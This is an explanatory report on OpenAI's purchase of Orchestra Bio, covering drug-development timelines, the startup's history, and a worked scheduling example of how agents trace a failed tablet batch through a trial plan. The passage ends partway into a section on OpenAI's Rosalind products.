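# OpenAI's acquisition of Orchestra Bio and its Rosalind life sciences suite

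## How a drug reaches approval and why the work is hard to coordinate

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had acquired Orchestra Bio, a startup whose AI software helps drug companies coordinate the development of new medicines. OpenAI plans to add the startup's team and technology to Rosalind, its brand of AI models and tools for life sciences research. Orchestra's product helps with the years of scheduling and following up that come after someone has found a promising molecule.

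### From target to approval

Developing a pill for an inflammatory bowel disease, for example, begins with a target, usually a protein whose activity helps cause the illness. Researchers gather evidence that blocking the protein would help patients, then look for a molecule that blocks it by testing large numbers of compounds and chemically altering the promising ones. A chart in PPD's *Drug Development Process* (PPD runs trials for drug companies) shows 10,000 to 15,000 compounds at the start, 250 in preclinical study, five in human trials and one approved drug. A drug program is all the work on one such candidate, from laboratory to approval.

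Preclinical studies come next. Scientists test the candidate in cells and animals to learn which organs it harms, at what dose, and how long it stays in the body. Meanwhile, chemists work out how to manufacture it. Early experiments need only a few grams made in a laboratory, but later animal studies and human trials need far more, with consistent purity and in tablets that remain stable in storage. Material for people must also meet good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding quality rules for making medicines. The responsible staff must formally approve each batch for patients before it goes to a clinic, a step called batch release. The usual timelines don't list manufacturing as a separate stage because it runs alongside all the others, expanding as the trials grow.

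To test the pill in people in the United States, the company files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator. The application sets out the preclinical results, how the company makes the pill, and a detailed plan for the human studies. Trials may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects.

Phase I tests different doses for safety, generally in healthy volunteers. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* puts the number of participants at 100 or fewer. Phase II looks for signs that the drug helps patients with the disease, and enrolls perhaps 100 to 500 of them. Phase III usually needs thousands of patients to distinguish the drug's effect from chance. As a rule of thumb, if the expected advantage over a placebo is half as large, the trial needs four times as many patients. Spending rises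 as the trials grow. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* gives averages of $28 million for phase I, $65 million for phase II and $282 million for phase III. If the results are favorable, the company applies for approval and the FDA reviews the evidence. Some drugs skip phase III, as 7 of the 59 that the FDA approved in 2018 did.

*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reproduces a breakdown of average durations by Paul and colleagues that starts at discovery. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, an August 2026 paper, gives newer averages, for 2011 to 2020, but starts only at phase I.

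| Stage | Paul and colleagues | 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | not covered |
| Preclinical studies | 1 year | not covered |
| Phase I | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 years (to launch) | 1.3 years |
| Total | 13.5 years | 10.5 years from phase I |

Every trial phase is longer in the newer column, while review is slightly shorter. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but other data point the same way. *Changing R&D models* cites industry figures in which phase I lengthened by 58% between 2004 and 2012, and notes that FDA review became faster after a 1992 law let the agency charge companies for it.

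### Where "10 to 15 years" and "one in ten" come from

OpenAI's announcement of the Orchestra deal says a drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to go from target discovery to US approval, the same figure OpenAI gave in April in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Fierce Biotech's *OpenAI launches biotech-specific AI model dubbed GPT-Rosalind* attributes the figure to PhRMA, the trade association of the large drug companies in the United States. The figure is at least as old as PhRMA's *2008 Profile* (2008), which says researchers spend "between 10 and 15 years" on each potential medicine. PhRMA's *Profile 2013* (2013) cites three sources for it: a 2010 statistical sourcebook by Parexel, another company that runs trials; a 2004 review by Dickson and Gagnon; and a 2003 study of development costs by DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski. The PPD chart suggests how the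 range can be so wide. It allows 3 to 6 years before trials, 6 to 7 years for trials and half a year to 2 years for review, for a total of 9.5 to 15 years.

The Congressional Budget Office reports about 31 months of preclinical work and 95 months of clinical trials, a total of about 10.5 years. AARP's *The Drug-Making Process* gives a similar total of 128 months, citing a 2016 study by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. These totals are near the bottom of the 10-to-15-year range, but clinical development has since grown longer. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the research institute of IQVIA, a large company that runs trials for drug makers, put clinical development alone at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Adding the Budget Office's 31 months of preclinical work to the 2025 figure gives about 12.5 years. Adding Paul and colleagues' 5.5 years for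 discovery and preclinical work instead gives 15.5. These sums are approximate because they combine different samples, but they suggest that "10 to 15 years" is about right for a typical drug today, with an upper end that is perhaps a little low.

Development times vary widely between drugs. The Budget Office cites a sample of ten cancer drugs that took a median of 7.3 years from discovery to approval. For drugs against rare diseases approved between mid-2020 and mid-2023, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found a median of 7.2 years from the first trial to the application for approval. The IQVIA Institute found longer times when it measured from patent filing to launch, with yearly averages as high as 17 years and 7 months, for the drugs of 2008. Some of those molecules had probably gone undeveloped for a time after the patent.

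The success rate has a similar history. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* told readers in April that one in ten drugs entering clinical trials gets approved. A common modern source for this is an analysis by BIO, the biotechnology trade association, with two partners. As *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* summarizes it, the analysis covered 7,455 programs at 1,103 companies from 2006 through 2015. It estimated the share of drugs that passed each hurdle and multiplied:

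likelihood of approval = P(phase I) × P(phase II) × P(phase III) × P(approval after application)

The estimated chance of approval was 9.6%. This figure combines the pass rates of different drugs over the same ten years, rather than following one group from start to finish. Phase II had the lowest pass rate, at 30.7%. The Budget Office's figures show the same narrowing. Of 100 drugs that enter phase I, around 60 reach phase II, just over 20 reach phase III and about 12 win approval.

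Estimates of how often drugs fail in trials go back to the 1960s, when researchers surveyed drug companies. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected 25 studies of failure rates. The earliest data cover 211 compounds in trials between 1963 and 1965, of which 90.5% failed. The average failure rate fell to about 80% in the 1980s and returned to about 91% in the 2000s and 2010s. These are simple averages of overlapping datasets, so small changes mean little, and the return to the starting level is more certain than the dip. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, objected that earlier estimates relied on small samples from industry databases. They used data on 21,143 compounds, and some of their results differed from the earlier ones. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cites an average success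 rate of 14%, ranging from 3% to 45% depending on the disease and the type of drug. Because rates vary this much, the rough industry-wide figure of one success in ten is a poor guide to any particular program.

Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of drug failures to biology, meaning the drug did not work, was not safe, or behaved badly in the body. Several of them belong to organizations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and they count every undisclosed reason as non-biological, but the pattern holds in every decade they examined. Better coordination can do very little about a molecule that does not work, but it can affect how long the company takes to find out and how soon a good drug gets to patients. Success rates and timelines have moved separately of late, with IQVIA (2026) reporting steady success rates in the same year that timelines matched their longest of the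 past decade.

### Who does the work

A large drug company divides a program among departments for research, toxicology, manufacturing, quality, clinical operations (which runs the trials) and regulatory affairs (which deals with the FDA and its counterparts abroad). Outside organizations do much of the work. Contract research organizations (CROs), such as PPD, Parexel and IQVIA, run laboratory studies or clinical trials. Contract development and manufacturing organizations (CDMOs) develop the production process and make the drug. Trial sites, mostly hospitals and clinics, recruit the patients, treat them and record what happens. Regulators read the applications, send back questions, and can halt a trial.

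Outsourcing has grown along with small drug companies. According to the Congressional Budget Office, firms with annual revenues under $500 million accounted for more than 70% of the nearly 3,000 drugs in phase III in 2019. Companies with revenues under $100 million developed about a third of the new drugs approved since 2009. Such firms have few administrative staff, little experience of running trials and not much equipment. A firm with thirty employees and no factory cannot make its own tablets or supervise a trial in six countries, so it contracts out nearly everything. These figures are indirect evidence of outsourcing, because they show which firms hold the drugs rather than how much work goes to contractors. The Budget Office also reports that over three decades, other drug companies acquired about a fifth of drugs in development, or the firms developing them. Each time, the buyer had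 to take over the plans and records too.

Every contract adds another handover. Before the first volunteer swallows the bowel pill, the drug company needs at least the final report on the animal studies from one CRO, a released batch of tablets from the CDMO, and signed agreements with the trial sites, which a second CRO may be negotiating. Each supplier keeps a schedule for its part of the work in its own system. Only the drug company needs all the schedules in one place, and its program manager may have to assemble them from emails, meeting notes and spreadsheets. If the CDMO writes that the tablets will be three weeks late, the master spreadsheet is wrong until somebody reads the message and works out what else has to move. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of suppliers. Five organizations form ten pairs and ten organizations form 45, though not every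 pair works together.

OpenAI's announcement describes the same problem, with teams working across departments and outside partners and "often relying on disconnected systems." OpenAI now owns a product meant to fix this problem, and most descriptions of it come from companies that own such products. These descriptions show that scattered plans are a familiar complaint, but not how common they are or how much they cost.

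Time when no work is being done on the drug would be a better sign, and there is some data on it. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) lists the gaps between trials, slow enrollment, and the length of the trials themselves as things that slow development. IQVIA also has an interest, because it sells services to speed all of this up, but its figures are based on the dates of actual programs. Companies need some of the time between trials to analyze the data, consult the regulator, raise money, and sometimes decide whether to continue. The gaps are therefore an upper limit on the time that coordination could save between trials, and the actual saving may be much smaller.

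Much of the usual drug development timeline comes from doing steps one after another, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed. According to the Budget Office, manufacturers combined phase I and phase II trials and built production capacity while trials were still running. A year after the first US case, three of the federally backed vaccines had emergency authorization, whereas it ordinarily takes several years just to reach phase III. But the federal government had also committed more than $19 billion to seven manufacturers. A company normally waits for trial results before it builds a factory because the drug will probably fail. Much of the waiting in an ordinary program is a financial decision like this one, so a better schedule would not remove it.

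### Discovery, operations and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. The tools might let it search a database, read a mailbox or edit a spreadsheet. To keep a trial's schedule current, an agent could read the latest message from a CDMO, compare the promised date with the plan, look up which tasks need the tablets, and draft a note to the person in charge. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) says scientists use Orchestra's platform to give agents jobs such as monitoring studies, tracking timelines and spotting likely delays.

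Most talk of AI and medicine concerns drug discovery, which means finding a molecule worth testing. Drug development operations means moving that molecule forward by ordering the studies, booking the factory, opening the trial sites, and assembling the applications. In Paul and colleagues' breakdown, discovery takes 4.5 of the 13.5 years and development takes the other nine. Even so, investors have put more than $17 billion into AI-driven discovery since 2019, according to a January 2026 estimate by the data firm PitchBook, cited by Fierce Biotech. At the time of the estimate, drugs developed with AI had yet to reach large-scale trials. OpenAI's first life sciences model, introduced in April, was also aimed at "the early stages of discovery."

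The two kinds of tool also differ greatly in how long they take to evaluate. It takes years of trials to learn whether a molecule proposed by an AI system is any good, but only weeks to learn whether a scheduling agent caught a late shipment. Yet the two kinds of work often affect each other. An unexpected liver finding in an animal study is a scientific result, and it may also be a reason to postpone a trial, order lower-strength tablets and rewrite part of an application. Mills reports that OpenAI and Orchestra want agents that can connect a laboratory finding to the decisions and next steps it calls for.

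## Orchestra Bio from its founding in 2022 to the sale

Ashoka Rajendra founded Orchestra Bio in San Francisco in the fall of 2022 and ran it as chief executive. Rajendra had worked at Benchling, which sells software that laboratories use to record experiments and track samples. The startup often called itself just Orchestra, but it is unrelated to Orchestra BioMed, a Nasdaq-listed device maker.

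Rajendra probably did not start the company alone. Orchestra's *Senior Software Engineer*, an undated job advertisement that was online by October 2024, describes a founding team with experience at Benchling, Apple and Salesforce. Simplify's *Orchestra Bio*, a profile on a job-search site, credits Rajendra and Andy Xu with persuading the investors. Xu may have been a cofounder, but the profile gives Xu no title. Built In's *Orchestra*, a profile on another job site, dates the founding to 2021, but the company's own date is more reliable.

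### Software shared between companies

Orchestra first planned to build software that several companies would use together. In its early job advertisement, Orchestra argued that startups, contractors and large drug companies increasingly develop new biotechnology products together, as they had with COVID-19 tests and vaccines, but that the software for such collaboration had barely improved. It wanted to put "biotech collaboration a click away." Besides medicines, the advertisement mentioned engineered crops and sustainable consumer and industrial goods. Orchestra said it already had customers with a range of scientific uses, but named none.

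In the summer of 2026, Simplify's profile still described this version of the product, with features for finding and managing partners, sharing data, running joint projects, and governance (who may decide what). For the bowel pill, the drug company, its CRO and its CDMO would work from one shared project. When the tablets were going to be three weeks late, the CDMO would change the date there, and everyone would see it.

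Such a system has a weakness, which is that suppliers have to use it too. A CDMO with dozens of clients already keeps its own schedule and has little reason to re-enter its dates in software chosen by one small client. Orchestra may have run into this problem, since its later descriptions are mostly about planning inside the customer's own company. This is a guess, as the company did not give this reason in its job advertisements or event invitations.

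By the time of the early advertisement, Orchestra had raised a seed round, a startup's first sizable investment, from the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, 8VC, Insight Partners and Definition. Simplify, citing the site VentureCapitalTracker, reports that Orchestra also won pilots and dozens of design partners before general release. A design partner tries an unfinished product and tells the developer what to change, often without paying much. Dozens of them would therefore show that many biotech companies recognized the problem, but not that they would buy its product.

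### Planning software and $20 million

Orchestra avoided publicity until August 2025. In a January job advertisement, *Senior Backend Engineer* (2026), the company reported $20 million in funding and listed a fifth investor, Haystack, in addition to the four from the seed round.

Sources disagree on how that money divides into rounds. Simplify refers to a Series A, the round that usually follows the seed, in 2025, but hotfix.jobs' *Orchestra Bio*, a job-board profile from July 2026, still has the company at the seed stage. Haystack's absence from the earlier list suggests that at least some money came later, and the $20 million is probably the total raised up to 2025. Simplify also mentions debt financing in 2026, which no other source confirms. AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026) gives the same total at the time of the sale, so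 any loan was either small or left out of the count.

The product had changed by January 2026. Orchestra now promised to connect "science, operations, and finance" in one place and to make every research dollar count. The advertisement lists the parts of the product that a new engineer would work on:

- tools for comparing different routes to market by time, money and technical risk
- displays of how one team's tasks depend on another's, for scientists, program managers and executives
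- pages where researchers manage their studies and record progress from day to day
- language-model features that draft and evaluate scenarios, and look for progress and risks in text such as notes and reports

An invented example shows why the money belongs in the same plan as the science. Suppose a company with a single drug spends $1 million a month on staff and rent. It can order the phase II tablets now, for $3 million, or wait for the phase I results and start phase II six months later. If phase I has a 60% chance of success, then:

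expected waste from ordering early = 0.4 × $3 million = $1.2 million

expected saving from ordering early = 0.6 × 6 months × $1 million = $3.6 million

Ordering early looks better by $2.4 million. But if the company has only $2 million to spare before the phase I results, it can't pay for the tablets unless it raises money first. The chemists know how long the tablets take, the clinical team has a view on the 60%, and the finance department knows the bank balance. Because these numbers are in three separate spreadsheets, the company may not notice that it has a choice.

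The output of such software is only as reliable as the estimates people enter. With a 20% chance of success in phase I, the expected waste would be $2.4 million and the expected saving $1.2 million, so waiting would be the better choice. Companies have little basis for choosing between such estimates for a new molecule, so the software may be more useful for showing which assumption the answer depends on than for the answer itself.

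The January advertisement required experience with ordinary business software, including a standard database, but listed experience with AI only as a preference. The company mentioned connecting to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or similar suppliers, writing instructions for them, and retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and passes them to the model before it answers. So Orchestra was most likely building its product on other companies' language models rather than training its own. Its own contribution would have been the structure around the model: the plan, the links between tasks, and the connections to a customer's records.

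Outsiders could not check which laboratory, finance or email systems the product could read. API Evangelist, a site that catalogs the interfaces through which programs can use a company's software, found almost no public documentation of Orchestra's interfaces beyond a description and a link. The connections may still have existed, since business software companies often show such documentation only to customers.

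### Agents that monitor the plan

By the spring of 2026, Orchestra was presenting itself as a company that builds AI agents. One of the first places it did so was a lunch at MBC BioLabs, a San Francisco incubator that rents laboratory space to young biotech companies. The invitation, *R&D Management + Ramen*, announces a partnership between Orchestra and the incubator and offers a five-minute introduction and a live demonstration. At the event, which had taken place by April, Orchestra described its agents as automatically checking progress, risks and outcomes "against scientific and financial plans" to help with decisions about funding, timelines and scenarios.

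The agents still needed the planning software, because an agent can only tell that a study is late if it has a record of when the study should have finished. In the earlier product, a person had to update the plan whenever the CDMO emailed about the tablets, but an agent could itself check the email against the plan. This also avoids the first product's weakness, because the CDMO can keep emailing without ever opening Orchestra's software.

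The obvious danger is that an agent misreads an email. "The tablets will ship on the 14th" might refer to the trial batch or to samples for a stability test, and an agent that picks the wrong one would raise a false alarm or miss a real delay. A program manager who gets many false alarms will stop reading them. Orchestra's public descriptions do not include an error rate or details of how much of the plan an agent could change without a person's approval.

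Orchestra's switch to agents is hard to date exactly. In January the job advertisement listed the language-model features last and did not use the word "agent". By spring the company's pitch was entirely about agents. The software may have changed that fast, since a team with a working plan database could add agents fairly quickly, or Orchestra may have renamed existing features to sound more fashionable. Probably some of both happened. At the time of the sale, the tasks that Mills reported scientists giving to the agents closely matched the spring description.

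AiSeek instead says that Orchestra built "specialized computational biology workflows," which would mean analyzing biological data, for example to choose a drug target. This seems to be wrong, because Orchestra's own descriptions are all about managing the work, and OpenAI also describes the platform as a way for biopharma teams to coordinate drug development.

### Staff, customers and results

Orchestra was a small company throughout. Simplify, citing the data firm Caplight, lists 20 employees by July 2026, up 18% in a quarter. That implies about 17 a quarter earlier, which matches Built In's count, so the two figures may come from different months. The job boards otherwise give only broad ranges, 11 to 50 on Simplify and 1 to 50 on hotfix.jobs. All three openings on hotfix.jobs in July were for engineers.

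As a rough guess from those numbers, Orchestra spent about $12 million in its first four years if it averaged ten employees at $300,000 each per year, including overheads. The remaining $8 million would pay for 20 people for about 16 months, or longer with customer revenue or a loan, or shorter with higher salaries. On these assumptions, Orchestra did not have to sell in October 2026, but it would have needed to start raising money again within the year.

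Orchestra also faced much larger competitors. Simplify warns that Microsoft, Benchling and Smartsheet, which sells project-planning software, could add similar features to products that drug companies already use. It adds that large drug companies and CROs are slow to buy, which is hard on a 20-person firm.

Some drug companies may have been building agents for themselves. Orchestra Bio's *Agents for R&D*, the invitation to a dinner in Boston that was online by May 2026, lists Rajendra and demonstrations by staff of four drug developers:

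| Company | Presenter's job |
|---|---|
| Accent Therapeutics | vice president of program leadership and operations |
| Nimbus Therapeutics | vice president of computational biology |
| Pheon Therapeutics | vice president of clinical development |
| Metaphore Bio | director of research informatics and data architecture |

The evening was full, with a waiting list. The invitation doesn't call these four companies Orchestra's customers. According to it, the presenters would show "exactly how they built" their agents, which suggests they made them themselves, with or without Orchestra's help. Only two of the four presenters, those from Accent and Pheon, had jobs close to the work that Orchestra's product was for. The dinner is decent evidence that biotech companies were using agents by early 2026, but weak evidence about who was buying Orchestra's product.

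No customer can be confirmed by name. In January Orchestra said its customers worked on neurodegeneration, cancer, metabolic disease and biomanufacturing, but named none. The MBC BioLabs partnership gave Orchestra a way to meet startups that might buy the product, but it is unknown how many of the incubator's tenants did. The figure of "dozens" of design partners comes from VentureCapitalTracker via Simplify, and may well have started with the company or its investors.

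Neither Orchestra nor any customer appears to have published a measured result for the product's benefits. hotfix.jobs repeats a claim that the platform brings treatments forward faster and more reliably, but gives no figure. An effect on approval dates would have been impossible to show by the sale, because even a customer who signed up at the founding would have used the software for only four years, and drugs approved in the 2010s took an average of 10.5 years to get from phase I to approval. Smaller effects would have shown up within months. A customer could have counted how many late deliveries the agents caught before the program manager did, how many of the agents' warnings were false, and how many hours a week the staff still spent updating the plan.

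## How software traces a delay through a drug program

Suppose a manufacturing batch fails and puts the start of a trial at risk. The program manager has to work out how late the drug will be, what else the delay will hold up, and what the company can do about it. Much of this is arithmetic, using a method that Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s to plan work on chemical plants. Ordinary project-planning software has included it for decades. Orchestra has published little about how its product calculates dates, but any software that does this job needs a similar method.

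### Dependencies, slack and the critical path

The software stores the plan as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a task with an estimated duration. Each arrow is a dependency, meaning one task cannot start until the other is finished. The arrows must not form a loop, because none of the tasks in it could ever start.

A hypothetical company is preparing a phase II trial of the bowel pill. Its CDMO needs 8 weeks to make the tablets, 4 weeks for release testing (the laboratory tests a batch must pass before it can go to patients) and 2 weeks to ship them to the hospitals. Meanwhile, the company's lawyers need 18 weeks to agree contracts with the trial sites. The trial can't start until the tablets have arrived and the contracts are agreed.

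The software first works forward through the graph, using two rules:

earliest start of a task = latest finish among the tasks it depends on

earliest finish of a task = earliest start + duration

The tablets reach the hospitals in week 14 (8 + 4 + 2), counting from the day the work begins. The contracts are not ready until week 18, so the trial starts then.

Next, the software works backward from week 18 to find the latest each task can start without delaying the trial. Shipping takes two weeks, so it must start by week 16. Testing must then start by week 12 and production by week 4. The difference between a task's earliest and latest start is its slack, which is how long the task can be delayed without delaying the trial.

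| Task | Depends on | Duration (weeks) | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the tablets | nothing | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Release testing | tablets made | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Shipping | testing finished | 2 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Site contracts | nothing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The site contracts have no slack, so if they are a week late, the trial is too. They form the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest possible finish. The tablets can be up to four weeks late without delaying the trial, but the three tablet tasks share those four weeks. If production overruns by three weeks, testing and shipping can overrun by only one week in total.

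A list of late tasks is therefore not much use without the graph. In this plan, a one-week slip in the contracts needs urgent action, but an email from the CDMO reporting that the tablets will be three weeks late does not.

### When the batch fails

In week 8, a check at the end of production shows that the tablets are unusable. The CDMO can make another batch, but its first free production slot is three weeks away. The new tablets will reach the hospitals in week 25:

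8 + 3 (wait) + 8 (production) + 4 (testing) + 2 (shipping) = 25

That is 11 weeks later than planned. The slack absorbs four of those weeks, so the trial slips by seven. The critical path now runs through the tablets, and the contracts have gained seven weeks of slack. If the company was paying its lawyers extra to hurry, it can stop and may want to spend the money on an earlier production slot instead. Each week saved there brings the trial a week closer, until the contracts become the limit again at week 18.

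The company could also use a second manufacturer, which has a free slot but needs six weeks of technology transfer. During those weeks, the first manufacturer hands over its recipe, equipment settings and test methods, and the second learns to reproduce the tablets. The trial would then start in week 28 (8 + 6 + 8 + 4 + 2).

Or the company could use a small reserve batch it made earlier. Even if the reserve still needs testing and shipping, it can reach the hospitals by week 14, so the trial can start on time. But the reserve will last only until week 25, when the remade batch is due to arrive.

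| Response | Trial starts | Delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remake at the same CDMO | week 25 | 7 weeks | the new batch fails for the same reason |
| Second manufacturer | week 28 | 10 weeks | the transfer takes longer than planned |
| Reserve batch, then the remake | week 18 | none | the reserve runs out before the remake arrives |

Using the reserve batch allows the earliest start but leaves no slack for the remake. Suppose getting the slot, production, testing and shipping each have a 90% chance of being on time, and no step can make up for a delay in another. The chance that all four are on time is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In roughly one case in three, patients would run out of tablets partway through treatment. This could harm them and ruin their data, which is probably worse than starting late.

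The second manufacturer looks like the worst choice, but it may not be. If the remake also fails, at the end of production in week 19, and the CDMO again needs three weeks to find a slot, the trial will start in week 36. With p as the chance of a second failure, and assuming that a third batch would succeed:

expected start with the remake = 25 + 11p

This is later than week 28 if p is more than 3/11, or about 27%. The comparison favors the second manufacturer because it assumes that firm's first batch will succeed and ignores the cost of the transfer. Since the choice depends on p, the company most needs to find out why the first batch failed. A repeat is unlikely if a worker set a machine wrongly, but the risk could well be above 27% if the recipe is unreliable. In that case, a second manufacturer using the same recipe might have the same trouble.

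Ordinary scheduling software can also handle uncertain durations. A planner enters a range for each task, and the software runs the plan thousands of times, picking a random duration from each range, to produce a spread of possible start dates.

### What a language model adds

The software can't start any of these calculations until it has a record that the batch failed. A language model can create that record from the CDMO's message. Otherwise, a person would have to read the message and enter the information by hand.

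In a typical design, a program sends the model the message and the relevant part of the plan. The model returns a short record containing the affected task, what has changed, any new date, and the supporting sentence, quoted from the message. The program checks that the task exists and that the quoted sentence is in the message. A person can then approve the change, and the scheduler recalculates the dates.

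The model can also look for missing dependencies by comparing the plan with other documents. For example, the second manufacturer's proposal might include a study, missing from the plan, to confirm that its tablets match the original ones. Production at the second manufacturer ends in week 22, so a six-week study run alongside the four weeks of release testing would end in week 28. The trial would then start in week 30, two weeks later than the plan shows. The model suggests the missing dependency, and the scheduler calculates the delay.

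Drafting options may be the most useful addition, because a scheduler can calculate the result of any change to the plan, but somebody has to think of the change. For example, the company could start with the reserve batch and enroll patients more slowly. Suppose it had planned for two patients to join each week, each using one bottle of tablets a week. The reserve's 56 bottles would last exactly seven weeks, to week 25 (2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 + 14 = 56). If only one patient joins each week, the reserve lasts ten weeks, to week 28 (1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55). That gives the remake three weeks of slack, provided that each patient's treatment lasts at least ten weeks.

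Slower enrollment would leave the trial with 7 patients by week 25 instead of the planned 14. At two a week, enrolling the missing seven would take three and a half weeks, which is still only half the delay of waiting for the remake. A good program manager might think of this plan without help, but probably not while two other programs are also in trouble.

There are good reasons to leave the dates to a scheduler, even though a current language model could do all the sums in this example correctly. A real plan may have hundreds of tasks, and a scheduler gives the same answer each time for the same inputs. Anyone who doubts a scheduler's date can follow the chain of tasks behind it, whereas checking a date that a model produced directly means redoing the calculation.

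People should choose between the options. The choice depends on how likely the batch is to fail again, how much a gap in treatment would harm patients, and how much money the company can risk. The model can collect evidence on all of these, but the company is accountable for the decision, and the law requires people to carry out some steps, such as batch release.

### Where Orchestra's product fits

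Orchestra has publicly described what its product does in some detail but has said very little about how it works. In a profile for an industry summit in Boston in October 2025, Orchestra contrasted its platform with traditional planning tools that "only organize work." It said the platform tracked progress against the plan autonomously and read scientific reports to assess whether a team was reaching its milestones. The platform also connected to accounting systems to show where spending differed from the budget. Orchestra said this sort of analysis otherwise takes weeks of manual effort but gave no measurements.

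Orchestra's job advertisement *Senior Platform Engineer* (2026) describes AI that extracts "signals" from meeting transcripts, documents and operational data. A signal is presumably news that matters to the plan, like the failed batch. The advertisement doesn't mention email, which a CDMO would often use to report such a failure. Email may count as a document, or the product may have picked up the news only once someone discussed it in a recorded meeting.

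EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026) reports that when something changes in a program, the software traces the likely effects on the rest of it. The agents gather the relevant facts and suggest what could be done, but the decisions stay with scientists and program leaders. This is close to the general division of labor:

| Step | Best suited to | Public description of Orchestra's product |
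|---|---|---|
| Notice that the batch failed | language model | reads transcripts, documents and operational data |
| Match the news to a task | language model, with a person checking | tracks progress against the plan; method not described |
| Recalculate the dates | scheduler | shows effects on other work; method not described |
| Draft possible responses | language model | agents assemble responses |
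| Calculate dates for each response | scheduler | compares scenarios; method not described |
| Choose a response | person | scientists and program leaders decide |

Orchestra probably used ordinary code for the dates. Its platform advertisement lists financial modeling and AI workloads separately, and Orchestra asked for backend engineers with experience of systems in which a change in one area spreads to others. Both advertisements fit a conventional scheduler with language models around it, but this is thin evidence, and neither mentions slack or a critical path.

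### How such an agent can go wrong

A missing dependency can make every later calculation wrong. In the failed-batch example, the plan has the CDMO starting again in week 11, when it next has a slot. But the company may not want to risk a second batch until it knows what ruined the first. If the investigation takes five weeks, it ends in week 13, and the company loses the slot. If the next slot is in week 16, the tablets arrive in week 30. If the company had started the trial with the reserve batch and enrolled patients at the normal rate, it would then have no tablets for five weeks.

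A language model might find this dependency if the company's agreement with the CDMO requires an investigation before a remake. It is much less likely to find an unwritten rule that everyone in the quality department follows. A program manager could learn of the rule by asking the quality department what has to happen before production restarts.

Date formats can also cause errors. If a European CDMO writes that its slot opens on 03/04, it probably means April 3, but an American reader would take it as March 4. Because the remake is on the critical path, the American reading would make the trial's start date 30 days too early. The same mistake in a site contract, which now has seven weeks of slack, would leave the start date unchanged, so nobody would have a reason to look for it until another delay used up the slack. An agent should ask about any ambiguous date, even when the task does not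 look urgent, and keep the original wording next to the date it enters.

The plan can also be out of date. Suppose the contract negotiations have slipped from week 18 to week 24, but nobody has updated the plan. The agent reports that the failed batch will delay the trial by seven weeks, and that the reserve batch would save all seven. But the trial can't start before week 24, so the reserve would save only one week. The company might put a lot of work into releasing and shipping tablets that then sit in hospital pharmacies.

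Agents may make this problem worse in some parts of the plan. If an agent updates the manufacturing dates every day, people will come to trust the plan and stop checking it. But the agent may have no access to the lawyers' messages, and then the contract dates will become outdated without anyone noticing. Showing when someone last confirmed each date would help, since a manager could see that no one had confirmed the contract dates for two months.

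Errors are probably hardest to catch in well-written options. An agent might recommend the reserve batch and explain, correctly, that the tablets can arrive by week 14 and that there are enough to last until week 25. But if the tablets expire in week 22, patients will have nothing to take for three weeks. The scheduler will not catch this unless the plan includes the expiry date, and the manager has little reason to suspect a problem because all the sums are right. It would be safer for the agent to list what each option assumes, with the document that supports each assumption, and to say when it has found no such document, so that someone knows to check the label for the expiry date.

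These errors do more damage if the agent can change the plan without approval, because later calculations will build on the wrong date. But a manager who has to approve fifty small changes each morning will soon stop reading them. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent record small changes itself and require approval for anything that uses up most of a task's slack or moves the start of the trial. This still depends on the graph being right, because the software calculates slack from the dependencies in the graph.

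Requiring a manager's approval also doesn't protect against the agent missing an option. A manager who receives a comparison of the remake, the second manufacturer and the reserve batch may choose the best of the three without thinking of slowing enrollment.

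## OpenAI builds Rosalind, April to October 2026

OpenAI had worked with drug companies for several years before it made a product specifically for them. Moderna, the vaccine maker, gave ChatGPT to its staff. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to build AI software for drug development with Sanofi, a large French drug company, and Formation Bio, a startup that takes on drug candidates and runs their trials. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic.

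On April 16 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a language model specialized for life sciences research, as a preview for selected customers in the United States. OpenAI named the model after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. The company listed Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among its customers, but gave no measured results from their work. Over the next six months OpenAI added tools, a newer model and a workspace, and put them all under the Rosalind brand.

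### The model and its tools

Axios described scientists as overwhelmed by data from fields such as genomics and protein analysis. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, said at the launch that the company designed GPT-Rosalind to reason better about such fields.

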